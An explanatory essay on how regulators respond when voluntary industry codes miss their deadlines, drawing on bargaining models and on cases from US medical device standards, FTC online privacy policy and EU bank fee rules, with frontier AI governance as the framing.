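# What regulators do when voluntary industry codes miss their deadlines, and what this means for frontier AI

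## How a voluntary code with a deadline works, and what can follow when the date is missed

A voluntary code is a set of practices that firms may choose to sign or follow, and that the industry usually writes itself or helps a regulator to write. Governments often set a deadline for the industry to produce a code that serves some public aim, such as fairer bank charges or safer medical devices, while the regulator holds binding rules in reserve as a fallback. Regulators in Europe and the United States have used such arrangements for decades in finance, product safety and data protection. Since 2023 governments have tried versions of them with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

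Some codes miss these dates by weeks, and others never deliver what was due. What happens next depends partly on the legal powers the regulator already has, and partly on bargaining, which is shaped by what firms think the regulator will do with those powers.

### Why regulators ask industry to write the rules

The most obvious reason for letting industry draft a code is that a company's engineers know how its product works and where it breaks, while a regulator may need a long time to catch up. Detailed statutory rules also go out of date when a technology changes quickly, so legislators tend to write a general duty and leave the detail to a document that is easier to revise.

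Another argument for voluntary measures is that they can cost less. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, applied this argument from pollution policy to a dispute about American food plants. The Department of Agriculture had recently ordered processors to run a system for controlling the points at which food can become contaminated, although some firms already ran one by choice. Environmental economists broadly agreed that rules prescribing a method had cut emissions, but at a higher cost than necessary, because a firm that only has to meet a result can look for the cheapest way to reach it.

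Regulators may also choose a code for its speed and the industry's consent. A code can avoid the political fight that usually comes before a statute, and Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* describes such agreements as less confrontational and less costly than conventional regulation. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* gives a more hopeful reason: leading firms can take self-regulation beyond existing standards and then help slower firms reach the same level.

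The arrangement that brings these benefits also brings risks, because it gives firms that would rather have no rule some control over when the rule arrives and how strong it is. *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, a paper from the Italian research foundation FEEM, treats the negotiation as a strategic game. In its model, bargaining can lead to the efficient level of emissions if only one clean-up technology exists. If the parties can negotiate any level and one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, emissions always end up above the efficient level. The state does better when discounting and bargaining costs are low, which fits the common intuition that a government in a hurry gets a weaker deal. A deadline puts pressure on the government as well as the firms. Some firms may also stay out of the agreement altogether.

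### Three failures and four responses

When people say a code failed, they may mean any of three things. The code may be late, with no finished text by the deadline. It may be inadequate, meaning that it would not achieve the public aim even if it were finished on time and every firm obeyed it. Or firms may follow it poorly, because few sign or because signatories break their commitments.

A regulator can tell from the calendar whether a code is late, but has to judge whether it is adequate, and the industry will dispute that judgement unless someone set the criteria beforehand. Poor compliance shows up only in monitoring, often years later. This happened with carmakers' agreements with the European Commission, the EU's executive, to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses these agreements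 to illustrate the European style of negotiated deal. The industry had committed to them, but average emissions still missed the agreed level, and the EU turned to binding limits in 2009.

A fallback can cover one kind of failure but not another. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission write common rules if the code for general-purpose AI models is unfinished by a set date or inadequate, but that clause does not cover a finished, adequate code that companies ignore. A regulator may also accept a weak code to meet the deadline, or miss the deadline by holding out for a stronger one, so a record of codes finished on time is weak evidence that the system works.

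When a voluntary code misses its deadline, the regulator can extend the deadline, let drafting continue without a new date and accept the code late, impose binding rules, or drop the matter.

Extending the deadline causes the regulator almost no immediate trouble, which is probably why it is tempting, but firms may conclude that the next date is flexible too. Accepting a late code can be sensible when the text is good and the delay short, since abandoning nearly finished work to start a formal rule would make the public wait longer. If the regulator imposes rules, it has to do the job it had hoped to avoid: drafting, consulting and getting the text through whatever vote the law requires. It also still lacks the knowledge that made it turn to industry. Dropping the matter is harder to spot, because an agency can do it without announcing anything. It can be reasonable if the problem has shrunk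 or the market has dealt with it.

The responses can also follow one another. A regulator may extend the deadline twice, accept a weak text, and legislate years later when complaints pile up. In such a case, the measured time to the fallback depends heavily on the starting point, and the first missed date is the fairest one to use.

### What stands behind the date

Regulators can have different powers to back up voluntary codes with the same deadline. Some hold a fallback power, meaning that a law already in force lets them impose the binding rule without going back to the legislature. Others can only threaten to seek new law. Fleckinger and Glachant model this weaker position. In their model, the regulator proposes a rule, but legislators decide whether to adopt it. The chance of success depends on how much effort the regulator puts into making the case, for instance by producing evidence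 that the pollution needs regulating or that the rule will not do too much harm to the firm's competitiveness. That effort takes staff and political attention away from other policies.

What follows a missed deadline also depends on whether the regulator "may" act or must. If it "may" act, it still has to decide whether to do so, and firms can lobby over that decision. With a duty to act, the law has already settled that question, and outsiders may be able to go to court if nothing happens. But a duty is less flexible, and can oblige an agency to publish a poor rule when a good code is three weeks from completion.

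The most important distinction is whether a code explains how to meet an underlying duty, meaning a legal obligation that applies with or without the code, or is itself the only source of obligation. If the code is the only source and never arrives, firms have no obligation. Where there is an underlying duty, firms must still meet it with less guidance, and the regulator can in principle enforce it directly. In practice, firms can fairly complain that they face penalties under a rule whose details nobody has settled, which can lead to requests to postpone the duty until the code is ready.

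### The European vocabulary, with a toy as the example

Under EU law, every toymaker has an underlying duty to ensure that toys for children under three don't choke them. To turn that duty into a test, the European Commission sends a standardisation request, with deadlines, to the European standards bodies, which are private organisations where industry experts do much of the drafting. The toy standard includes a small cylinder about the size of a young child's throat, and a toy fails if it, or a piece that comes off it, fits entirely inside.

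The Commission then cites the finished text in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A standard that the Commission has requested and cited in this way is called a harmonised standard. A toy that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities accept that it meets the matching legal requirements unless they can show that it does not. Toymakers may ignore the standard, but they must then get the toy approved by an independent test body before selling it. The same applies to a toy that no standard covers. A missing standard therefore adds delay and expense for firms without removing any of their obligations, so they have their own reason to want it finished.

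Some EU laws let the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, when a standard is missing or insufficient. It adopts them through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of an existing EU law after a committee of member states has voted on it. This is a fallback power in the strict sense. The Commission needs no new legislation to use it, but it does need people who can write the specification and enough votes in the committee.

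### How much a firm will accept

The best-known explanation of why a company would take on a burden that no law requires comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1995), whose book *Responsive Regulation*, first published in 1992, argued for combining persuasion with sanctions. In their enforcement pyramid, regulators begin at the wide base with conversation and appeals to responsibility, and climb towards harsher measures only if a firm does not cooperate. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the pyramid as arguably the most influential enforcement model of recent years. The pyramid followed Braithwaite's idea of enforced self-regulation. According to a chapter of *Regulatory Theory*, business contributes a good deal under that approach, but the state still sets the norms, monitors and enforces.

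A voluntary code sits near the base of such a pyramid, and the fallback sits higher up. Persuasion works at the base partly because firms can see the harsher measures at the top. When a code misses its deadline, the regulator ought to move up a step, and a regulator that can't do so has only persuasion left. Braithwaite recognized that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, so he proposed a variant in which they escalate by bringing in a network of other actors.

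Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, formalised the same intuition by modelling a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a legislature may or may not act. With a single firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, and a higher probability of legislation generally leads to a larger cut in pollution. If the probability is high enough, the cut can reach the socially best level, though this is not guaranteed. Their follow-up, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), became a standard reference.

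The core of the reasoning fits in one line. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides that draws on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, states it for a firm that has just received an offer: accept if the cost of the voluntary measures is no more than the probability of the law multiplied by the cost of complying with it. Since the law would arrive later, it makes sense to discount that future cost as well:

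highest acceptable burden = probability of the law × cost of the law ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years until it arrives

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would cost a firm 100. The firm puts the chance of that law at 40%, expects it in three years if it comes at all, and discounts the future at 10% a year. The expected cost is 40, and dividing by 1.1 three times gives a present value of about 30. The firm should accept a voluntary code only if it costs less than that. Now suppose the deadline for the code passes, the regulator does nothing, and the firm lowers its estimate of the chance of a law to 20%. The present value falls to about 15, so the regulator can get only half as much by agreement, even though the law would be just as strict.

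| Illustrative case (law costs 100, discount rate 10%) | Chance of the law | Years away | Burden the firm will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | 40% | 3 | about 30 |
| Date missed, no response | 20% | 3 | about 15 |
| Two-year extension, firm still believes the threat | 40% | 5 | about 25 |
| Regulator already holds the power and seems ready to use it | 80% | 1 | about 73 |

Extending the deadline weakens the regulator's threat even when nobody doubts its resolve, because a law that arrives later costs firms less. The last row shows why a fallback power is a much stronger threat than a promise to ask a legislature for one. This depends on the regulator being one that "seems ready to use it". If firms expect the power to go unused, the case belongs in the second row.

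The regulator has a limit too, and it moves in the same direction. An exercise in the SRCC slides gives enough numbers to see this. The benefit of cutting pollution by *a* units is 100*a* − *a*²/2. Each unit costs the firm 20 under a law but only 10 under a voluntary deal, and the law has a 50% chance. A legislature weighing benefit against cost would require 80 units. Refusing the deal therefore costs the firm an expected 800 (half of 80 × 20), and at 10 a unit it would accept a deal of up to 80 units. The regulator, for its part, can expect a net benefit of 1,600 from gambling on the law, and a deal of only 20 units already provides that. Anything between 20 and 80 leaves both at least as well off as no deal. (The answers printed in the slides are different and do not follow from their own formulas.)

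If the chance of the law falls to 25%, the range runs from about 9 to 40 units. The firm offers less, and the regulator has reason to accept less because its alternative has also become worse. An official who signs a weak code after a missed deadline may be making the best choice still available, and any mistake would have come earlier.

Segerson's food-safety version of the model also includes customer goodwill, possible subsidies, and the losses a firm suffers if contaminated food makes people ill. With no chance of regulation and no subsidy, the firm acts only if market rewards plus the fall in expected losses cover the cost. When regulation is certain, the firm does best to volunteer because it will bear the burden anyway, and volunteering earns more goodwill and lets it choose the cheapest method. Segerson also assumes that the voluntary measures match the mandatory ones, so no firm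 can hold off the law by doing less than the government's target. This is a major limitation because it excludes inadequate codes from the model.

Fleckinger and Glachant point out that Segerson and Miceli took the probability of legislation as given. In their own model, the regulator can influence it, and pushes for legislation only as far as the law's added benefit justifies the effort. If a firm has already made some improvements by itself, the law would add less, so the regulator tries less hard and legislation becomes less likely. A firm can therefore weaken the threat of legislation before negotiations begin by making modest early commitments. Fleckinger and Glachant found that this early self-regulation lowers social welfare when a negotiated agreement follows, but raises it when the regulator can only legislate. Both effects disappear if the regulator can influence how strict the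 law is but not how likely it is.

None of these models contains a deadline. The idea that a missed date makes firms think a law is less likely is an inference about what they learn from watching the regulator. Firms may instead think a law is more likely if the delay angers legislators or a scandal breaks in the meantime. The arithmetic does show that the regulator's response matters through its effect on how likely firms think a law is, so two regulators who grant identical extensions can get quite different codes afterwards.

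### Firms that stay out

With several firms instead of one, each would prefer that the others make the cuts needed to avoid a law. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms do not meet that target voluntarily. If both join the scheme, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100. If neither joins, the tax leaves each with $64.

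Each firm would most like to stay out while the other joins. But a firm that expects the other to stay out still does better by joining, since it then earns 84 rather than 64. So one firm joins, the other free-rides, and the industry still meets the target. Dawson and Segerson show that this holds more generally: a group of firms will usually volunteer even though others do not. This is wasteful because one firm makes all the cuts, including the expensive last ones, so combined profits before tax are 184, against 192 under the tax.

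A tougher target makes the arrangement less secure. With a goal of 12 units, a lone volunteer earns 36, the same as under the tax, so an outcome in which nobody joins also becomes stable. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. A 1997 European Environment Agency survey, quoted by Dawson and Segerson, found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms where a trade association was in charge, although some economists expect such associations to prevent it. The survey also raised the concern that free-riding could cause whole agreements to collapse.

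The example also assumes that the tax is certain to follow if the firms miss the target, and that everyone believes this. Any doubt about the tax weakens the lone volunteer's reason to join. An underlying duty helps in a way that a bigger threat does not, because a firm that refuses to sign the code must still meet the duty, so it saves much less by staying out.

### Whether legal threat improves self-regulation

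Several scholars have argued that voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. In *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review of the theory and evidence, Segerson (2018) cites this view but also notes that threats raise problems that subsidies and market rewards do not.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), one of the more careful tests of self-regulation, studied a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. It examined which of the facilities that had publicly committed to regulate themselves then improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

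The second result can be reconciled with the bargaining model because the two concern different stages. The model explains why a firm agrees to something, while Short and Toffel measured what facilities did after agreeing. A threat could lead firms to sign even if they don't intend to change much. The threats in their study also came from enforcers dealing with facilities already under a statute, whereas a missed code deadline usually raises the prospect of a new rule for a whole industry. And the facilities chose whether to commit, so those that did so unprompted may have been better run to begin with.

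The finding about surveillance is easier to generalize, since any code needs somebody to check whether firms follow it. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful alongside conventional enforcement but cannot replace it.

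## American device standards and online privacy, 1976 to 2001

In two early American cases, the binding rule largely did not take effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the power to set mandatory standards for medical devices, but no deadline for using it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, did set a deadline for online firms to protect their customers' privacy, but would have to ask Congress for a law if they missed it.

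### A standard for every medium-risk device

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. For class I, which included bedpans and tongue depressors, Congress relied on general controls such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Makers of class III devices, such as pacemakers, needed the FDA's approval before selling them. Class II covered devices in between, such as hearing aids and catheters. General controls could not make these safe enough, but engineers knew enough about them to write a performance standard, a binding rule on such things as materials, construction and testing.

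The definition of class II described a standard as "necessary" for each such device. The section on writing standards, however, provided only that the health secretary, who acted through the FDA, "may" issue one. The procedure gave outsiders the first chance to draft:

1. The FDA published a notice and gave anyone 15 days to ask for the device to move to another class. It had to answer such a request within 60 days of the notice.
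2. It then invited companies, other agencies and anyone else to submit an existing standard or offer to write one, again within 60 days. The notice set a period for the drafting, which the FDA could extend for good cause.
3. The FDA could adopt an existing standard as its proposal or give the work to a federal agency. Otherwise it had to accept at least one offer from a qualified drafter. Bidders disclosed their finances and conflicts of interest, and the FDA could pay part of their costs.
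4. If nobody came forward, the drafter gave up or the draft was unsatisfactory, the FDA could write the standard itself.
5. The FDA published the proposal, took comments and issued the final rule, which normally took effect at least a year later. If it abandoned the standard, it usually had to start moving the device to another class.

The procedure therefore included a fallback in case a draft was late or inadequate. But Congress set no deadline for the FDA to begin the procedure for any device, or to finish it for all of them.

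### Why no standards came

Seven years later, Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in *Federal Regulation of Medical Devices* (GAO, 1983) that the FDA had issued no performance standards, although expert panels had recommended more than 1,000 devices for class II. One person who had helped draft the law told the auditors that nobody had expected so many. Others said that panel members faced with three choices tended to pick the middle one, and that some had not understood what that choice would commit the FDA to do.

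An FDA bureau that had written radiation standards had needed more than three years and 40 staff-years for each. At that rate, 1,000 standards would take 40,000 staff-years to write, and the bureau estimated that enforcing each one would take another 24 staff-years every year. GAO reported an estimate that the whole job would take 120 years. Some of the experts it interviewed feared that a standard would be obsolete by the time the FDA published it.

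Voluntary standards filled part of the gap, sometimes with text that the government had paid for. In 1973, before the law passed, the FDA hired a laboratory in Utah to draft a standard for defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm. The laboratory wrote five drafts, and in 1978 the FDA gave the final version to a professional association for medical instrumentation. In April 1982, nine years after the work began, the American National Standards Institute, a private body, adopted it as a voluntary standard, which manufacturers did not have to follow.

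In February 1980 the FDA also proposed to officially endorse voluntary standards, and it listed 97 high-priority devices. Ten commenters objected that the agency had no legal authority for the policy and that its endorsement would turn private standards into regulation without public comment. The FDA's own lawyers agreed that the plan bypassed the required rulemaking procedure, and the agency dropped it in autumn 1981. By early 1983 it was again preparing mandatory standards, this time for 11 devices.

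None of the standards that the law called for had appeared by November 1989, when Bowsher, the head of GAO, testified to Congress. In *Medical Devices*, Bowsher (1989) counted 854 types of medium-risk device that lacked them. He suggested moving some types to the low-risk class, adopting voluntary industry standards for others, and saving the FDA's own effort for the most dangerous.

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) attributes the delay to a shortage of resources. Until standards were in place, a new class II device could reach the market on the same terms as a class I device. Its maker had to show only that it was substantially equivalent to one sold before 1976, and the FDA had never systematically reviewed the safety of those older devices.

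It is hard to tell whether the missing standards harmed patients. Most experts GAO interviewed in 1983 saw no sign of harm, and 30 of the 34 who gave an opinion wanted Congress to change the requirement. But GAO could not check their view, because the FDA had no comprehensive system for reporting device problems. A later GAO study of ten devices used in hospitals found that fewer than 1% of problems reached the FDA. When the agency began requiring reports from manufacturers in late 1984, the number of reports rose from about 2,500 a year to about 18,000. The small number of reports before then is therefore weak evidence that voluntary standards were enough.

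### Congress changes the duty

Congress responded in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 by reducing what the FDA had to do. The law replaced the compulsory performance standard for class II devices with "special controls", which the FDA could choose from a list that included guidelines, patient registries, monitoring after sale and, where the agency judged them necessary, performance standards. Congress also removed most of the old procedure for setting standards, including the offers to draft them. The FDA could now go straight to a proposed rule, with at least 60 days for comment and an invitation to submit existing standards.

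The FDA issued its first mandatory standard under the 1976 power in May 1997, nearly 21 years after Congress granted that power. The standard covered electrode lead wires, which connect patients to equipment such as apnea monitors, which sound an alarm when a baby stops breathing. Some wires ended in bare metal pins that could fit into a wall socket or a live power cord. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires* (1997), 24 infants and children received large shocks between 1985 and 1994, and five died.

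Before setting a standard, the agency warned manufacturers and users in 1985, stopped clearing new home monitors with exposed pins, and sent further alerts to hospitals in 1993. Many firms redesigned their products, and several standards bodies wrote voluntary requirements, but other firms kept selling unprotected replacement parts. In 1993 a 12-day-old baby died in a hospital that had bought a monitor with safe wires. Staff were using it with an unprotected cable from a second manufacturer and unprotected electrodes from a third.

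Firms that stayed out were especially dangerous here, because their products could undo a safety feature that another company had already built and sold.

Some commenters still asked the FDA to rely on voluntary standards, and one suggested that hospitals should fire any employee who plugged a patient's electrode wires into a power socket. The FDA refused both ideas. *Medical Devices; Proposed Performance Standards for Electrode Lead Wires* (1995) had contained a requirement of the agency's own, but the final rule replaced it with a clause from an international standard that many manufacturers already followed. The rule took effect after one year for wires used with the ten riskiest kinds of device, and after three years for the rest.

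The FDA took three years to get from its first notice of a possible rule to the final one, even with a simpler procedure, a known hazard and a borrowed text. Its radiation bureau used to take about as long. The standard also covered only one component, so it is weak evidence of whether the agency could have written hundreds of standards for whole machines.

Later in 1997 Congress gave voluntary standards the official role that the FDA had tried to give them in 1980. The *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* requires the agency to recognise appropriate standards from established national or international bodies. A manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to a recognised standard instead of submitting other evidence on the same point, much as European device makers can use harmonised standards. The FDA can still ask for the data behind a declaration, and a false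 declaration is illegal. Manufacturers may also choose to submit other evidence instead. They still had a duty to make safe and effective devices, while private bodies wrote most of the detailed standards.

### The FTC's deadline for online privacy

The FTC began with much less legal backing. Federal law already banned unfair and deceptive practices, so the agency could pursue a site that broke its own privacy promises. But in 1998 no general federal law required a site to make such promises, so most firms had no legal duty that a privacy code could explain.

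The FTC judged websites against four principles it called fair information practices. Notice meant telling people what data the site collected and how it would use that data. Choice meant giving them a say over further uses. Access meant letting them see the data and correct mistakes, and security meant protecting the data from loss or misuse. The agency also wanted some way to penalise firms that broke the rules.

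In its first survey, in March 1998, the FTC examined more than 1,400 sites in six samples. In June it announced that, in a sample of 674 sites chosen to represent all American commercial websites, only 14% gave any notice of what they did with personal information. The Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights* reported that about 85% of sites collected such information. It also quoted Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, warning firms to write privacy guidelines or risk having Congress do it for them.

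The FTC asked Congress to legislate at once on children's online privacy. For everyone else, the FTC (1998) testified in July that effective self-regulation had not yet emerged, and it gave industry until the end of the year to show broad and effective programmes. If industry did not, the FTC would consider new legal powers necessary.

Companies responded with the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition that published privacy guidelines, and with seal programmes, which let a site display a logo if it followed set rules. The FTC did not call for a general law at the end of 1998. It waited for another survey, and in July 1999 a majority of commissioners decided to give self-regulation more time, without setting a new deadline.

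### What the three surveys counted

Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, ran the second survey in March 1999. An FTC statement that year reported that 65.7% of sites posted some kind of privacy notice. But Culnan sampled from the busy sites that together received 98.8% of consumer traffic, while the FTC's 14% came from a sample of all commercial sites. An unknown part of the apparent increase is therefore due to the choice of sites.

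Culnan also checked for all four practices, which the 1998 survey had not done. Among sites that collected data, 12% addressed all four according to a draft, and 10% according to FTC testimony in May 2000.

The FTC ran the third survey itself in February and March 2000. According to its announcement, the survey covered a random sample of sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and the 100 most popular commercial sites in the United States. Nearly all of the sites collected personal information. Notices had become common, but FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* reported that only 20% of the random sample and 42% of the busiest sites addressed all four practices.

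| Survey | Sites covered | Posted any privacy notice | Addressed all four practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | 674 sites representing all US commercial sites | 14% | not measured |
| March 1999 | Sample of busy sites | 65.7% | 10% (12% in a draft) |
| Early 2000 | Random sample, 39,000 or more monthly visitors | 88% | 20% |
| Early 2000 | 100 most popular US commercial sites | 100% | 42% |

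All three surveys recorded what sites posted. A site could score well on security by claiming to protect data, whether or not it did. The 20% is therefore the share of sites that made the promises, and the share that kept them may have been even lower.

### A split vote and a change of chairman

In May 2000, almost 17 months after the deadline, the FTC recommended a law that would require consumer websites to follow all four practices. Mondaq's *ecommerce news* reported that the vote was 3–2 and called the recommendation a controversial change from the agency's usual reliance on self-regulation.

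The two commissioners outside the majority disagreed with it for different reasons. Swindle, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of policy unwarranted. Leary, in *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, accepted that some legislation was appropriate but thought clear and conspicuous notice would be enough in most cases. Four of the five commissioners therefore supported some kind of law but disagreed about how much it should require.

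The recommendation also came less than six months before a presidential election. CBS News reported that the Senate Commerce Committee had scheduled hearings, but that it was unclear whether Congress was serious about passing rules. In 2001 the new president, George W. Bush, replaced Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman since 1995, with Timothy Muris. That October Muris dropped the agency's threat, saying it was too soon to recommend broad online privacy legislation, and promised to put more resources into enforcing existing laws. Adults still had no general federal privacy law about a decade later, when the FTC backed another voluntary measure, Do Not Track.

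### Why children got a law

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998, four months after the FTC's first report and more than two months before the deadline for self-regulation. The law requires sites that knowingly collect personal information from children under 13 to get a parent's consent first. The FTC's detailed rules took effect in April 2000, 22 months after the agency asked for legislation. A month later, as WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law* noted, the sites covered by the law were still the only ones subject to mandatory federal privacy protections.

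This was only a partial fallback, and no missed deadline triggered it, because the FTC had never given industry extra time on children's privacy. The request was also narrower than the later proposal for general privacy rules. Legislators could agree that parents should control what websites learned from young children without settling how every online shop should give adults access to their files. A divided FTC sent Congress the general proposal two years later and soon stopped asking for it. These differences probably explain much of the outcome, though lobbying and other factors may also have mattered.

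The FDA's lead-wire standard also followed harm to children and dealt with one narrow problem. In both cases, a specific danger to an identifiable group led to a binding rule while the broader effort stalled, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Did the threat work?

The spread of privacy notices is the best evidence that the FTC's threat changed what firms did. Notices were rare in the 1998 sample but normal on busy sites within two years. They also had some legal force, because the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that broke its published promise. The agency needed no new law to do this, and it kept that power after 2001.

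Several things weaken this reading. The samples changed between 1998 and 1999, when the largest increase appeared. There was no comparison group of firms outside the FTC's authority. Companies also had commercial reasons to reassure customers nervous about shopping online, and the FTC had argued that better privacy would bring more people to the market.

Timing raises another difficulty. The samples were more alike between 1999 and 2000, and notices still rose from about 66% to 88% while coverage of all four practices doubled. Yet the FTC had let its deadline pass and explicitly given industry more time. Under the bargaining model, firms would have made less effort if they had concluded only that a law was less likely. They may have expected another survey, or the market may have caused much of the improvement.

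What firms left undone fits better with the reading that they outlasted the threat. Posting a notice takes little work, while giving millions of customers access to their records can mean rebuilding a database. In 2000, four-fifths of the random sample still did not address all four practices, and Congress never passed the law that would have required them to do so. Even the notices varied in value. In a letter on the FTC's May 2000 report, Leary warned that the mere mention of privacy could make consumers think they were well protected, and that many inconsistent claims could confuse them further. A cautious firm also had reason to keep its notice vague, because a vague notice contained fewer promises that the firm might break.

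The threat probably led firms to post notices sooner, but the surveys cannot show how much sooner. Firms then held out against the other three practices, which would have cost them more, until the demand ended.

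## European bank payments and account fees, 2002 to 2018

Unlike the FTC, the European Commission carried out its threats to seek new law in two cases involving Europe's banks. In one, the banks never finished the code on current account fees that the Commission had asked for. In the other, they built a common system for euro payments on time, but few of their customers moved to it. The Commission had no fallback power in either case, so it had to propose a law and wait for the European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, to pass it.

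### A request for comparable fees

In September 2009 the Commission reported that current account prices were almost impossible to compare. According to Agence Europe's *Commission says bank charges remain "opaque"* (2009), the experts behind the report had to go back to 66% of the banks they surveyed to work out what an account really cost. EU law already required banks to disclose their charges before and after a payment, but the European Commission's *Consultation on bank accounts* (2012) pointed out that the law had no specific rules on presenting charges or making them comparable.

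In August 2010 Michel Barnier, the commissioner for the internal market, asked the European Banking Industry Committee (EBIC), the industry's joint body in Brussels, to solve the problem by self-regulation. O'Donnell (2011) reported in *Michel Barnier, EU Executive, To Propose New Bank Fee Regulations* that the Commission wanted banks to use common terms for their services and to tell customers what they had paid. It also wanted consumer representatives closely involved, so BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, joined the talks.

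BEUC's *"Transparency and comparability of bank account fees" project* (2010) called for a code that covered every fee linked to a current account, with a single name for each service in each country. Banks would publish their prices in a standard brochure and could not charge any fee missing from it. They would also send customers free monthly and annual statements. Public authorities would enforce the code with sanctions, so it would hardly have been voluntary.

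The deadline moved at least once. In December 2010 Barnier gave banks until mid-2011 to publish their fees or face legislation, as Rega reported in *Barnier warns banks to publish fees by mid-2011* (2010). In July 2011 he said he was disappointed with their response and gave them until 15 September, according to RTÉ's *Barnier warns banks over transparency*.

### Why about ten services were not enough

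The banks eventually offered common terms and information for about ten services. BEUC rejected the plan in a press release of 21 November 2011, *Bank proposal on current account fee transparency*, and noted that the Commission had also criticised it as insufficient. EBIC had said it based the plan on BEUC's expectations, which BEUC denied.

BEUC worried mainly that banks could shift their charges to whatever the list left out. Its *Consultation on Bank Accounts* (2012) gave an example from France, where the highest court had forbidden banks to add a separate fee called a *frais de forçage* to certain overdrafts. The banks renamed it a *commission d'intervention* and kept charging for the same operation. French banks had also agreed to provide a list of ten basic fees from January 2011, but a French consumer group had found full price lists of around 20 pages with more than 300 fees.

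The banks' position had some basis. In the Commission's 2012 consultation, most of the industry warned that too much standardisation would make it harder for banks to offer different products. Many respondents wanted standardisation to start at national level because accounts differ greatly between countries. BEUC had also proposed standardising terms within each country first.

The talks ended in late 2011 without a code. A spokeswoman for Barnier said that self-regulation had "not worked" and that the Commission would legislate. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) said the initiative had "failed miserably, producing no results whatsoever". The Commission had already shown that it would tolerate some delay, so the thin content of the offer probably mattered more than the code's lateness.

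### Nearly seven years to a working rule

O'Donnell reported that the Commission would propose a law in 2012, which would take at least another year to pass. Barnier repeated the promise in January 2012, according to Agence Europe's *EU bank charge transparency rules* (2012). The Commission then consulted the public and received more than 120 replies. Its internal review board twice asked for better evidence and a clearer case for binding rules, and the Commission did not publish the proposal until May 2013.

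The legislators acted fairly quickly. Parliament voted 603 to 21 for the Payment Accounts Directive, according to Parltrack, and the EU adopted it in July 2014. A directive sets out what member states must achieve, and each state must then write it into national law. The deadline was 18 September 2016, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2014/92*.

The directive did not itself contain the common terms that the banks had failed to write. The European Union's *Directive 2014/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) set up a procedure for writing them:

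1. Each country drew up a provisional list of its most representative paid services, looking at which ones customers used most and which cost them most.
2. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, picked out the services common to most countries and proposed a standard term for each in every official EU language.
3. The Commission adopted the terms, and each country added them to its final list.

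The EBA also had to design and test two documents. The fee information document shows a bank's charges for the listed services in a fixed layout, so customers can compare accounts before choosing one. The statement of fees, provided at least once a year, shows what the customer has paid.

The EBA's drafts and the national laws were both due on 18 September 2016. The European Banking Federation's *Response to consultation on Guidelines aimed at standardisation of fee terminology* warned that this left banks no time to change their systems, and suggested earlier standards or a later start. The EBA opened the public consultation on the drafts four days after they were due (EBA, 2016). The final versions, in EBA's *Technical Standards on standardised terminology and disclosure documents under the PAD* (2017), date from May 2017, more than seven months late. The Commission approved the common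 terms that September. Banks in most of the EU had to provide the new documents from 31 October 2018. EUbusiness' *European banks offer fees transparency from 31 Oct* (2018) reported that France and Italy, which already had similar requirements, would follow by the end of July 2019.

| Stage of the fee rules | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of the talks to a proposal | May 2013 | 16 months |
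| From the proposal to an adopted directive | July 2014 | 15 months |
| From the directive to fee documents in banks | October 2018 | 51 months |

The fallback therefore took six years and ten months from the end of 2011, or about seven years and four months from the first missed deadline. Passing a new law took the first 31 months after 2011, but more than 60% of the delay came afterwards, and most of that was spent drafting terms and layouts. A fallback power could have saved the Commission much of the first 31 months, but someone would still have had to choose standard terms, such as the name for an overdraft fee, in every official language.

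Like the banks' rejected offer, the binding directive standardised terms only for the most representative services, to avoid overwhelming customers with information and to get the rules working sooner. BEUC had called partial standardisation unacceptable. But the directive gave the terms legal force and added the annual statement and free access to at least one independent comparison website in each country.

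None of this guaranteed cheaper accounts. After a British competition inquiry in 2008, banks made many changes to explain their overdraft charges more clearly. BEUC reported that the inquiry had put the banks' income from "insufficient funds" charges at £2.5 billion, and that a follow-up study found £2.52 billion for 2009. The example covers one kind of charge and predates the directive, but it is a reason to be careful about treating clearer documents as proof that customers were better off.

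### A switching code that arrived on time

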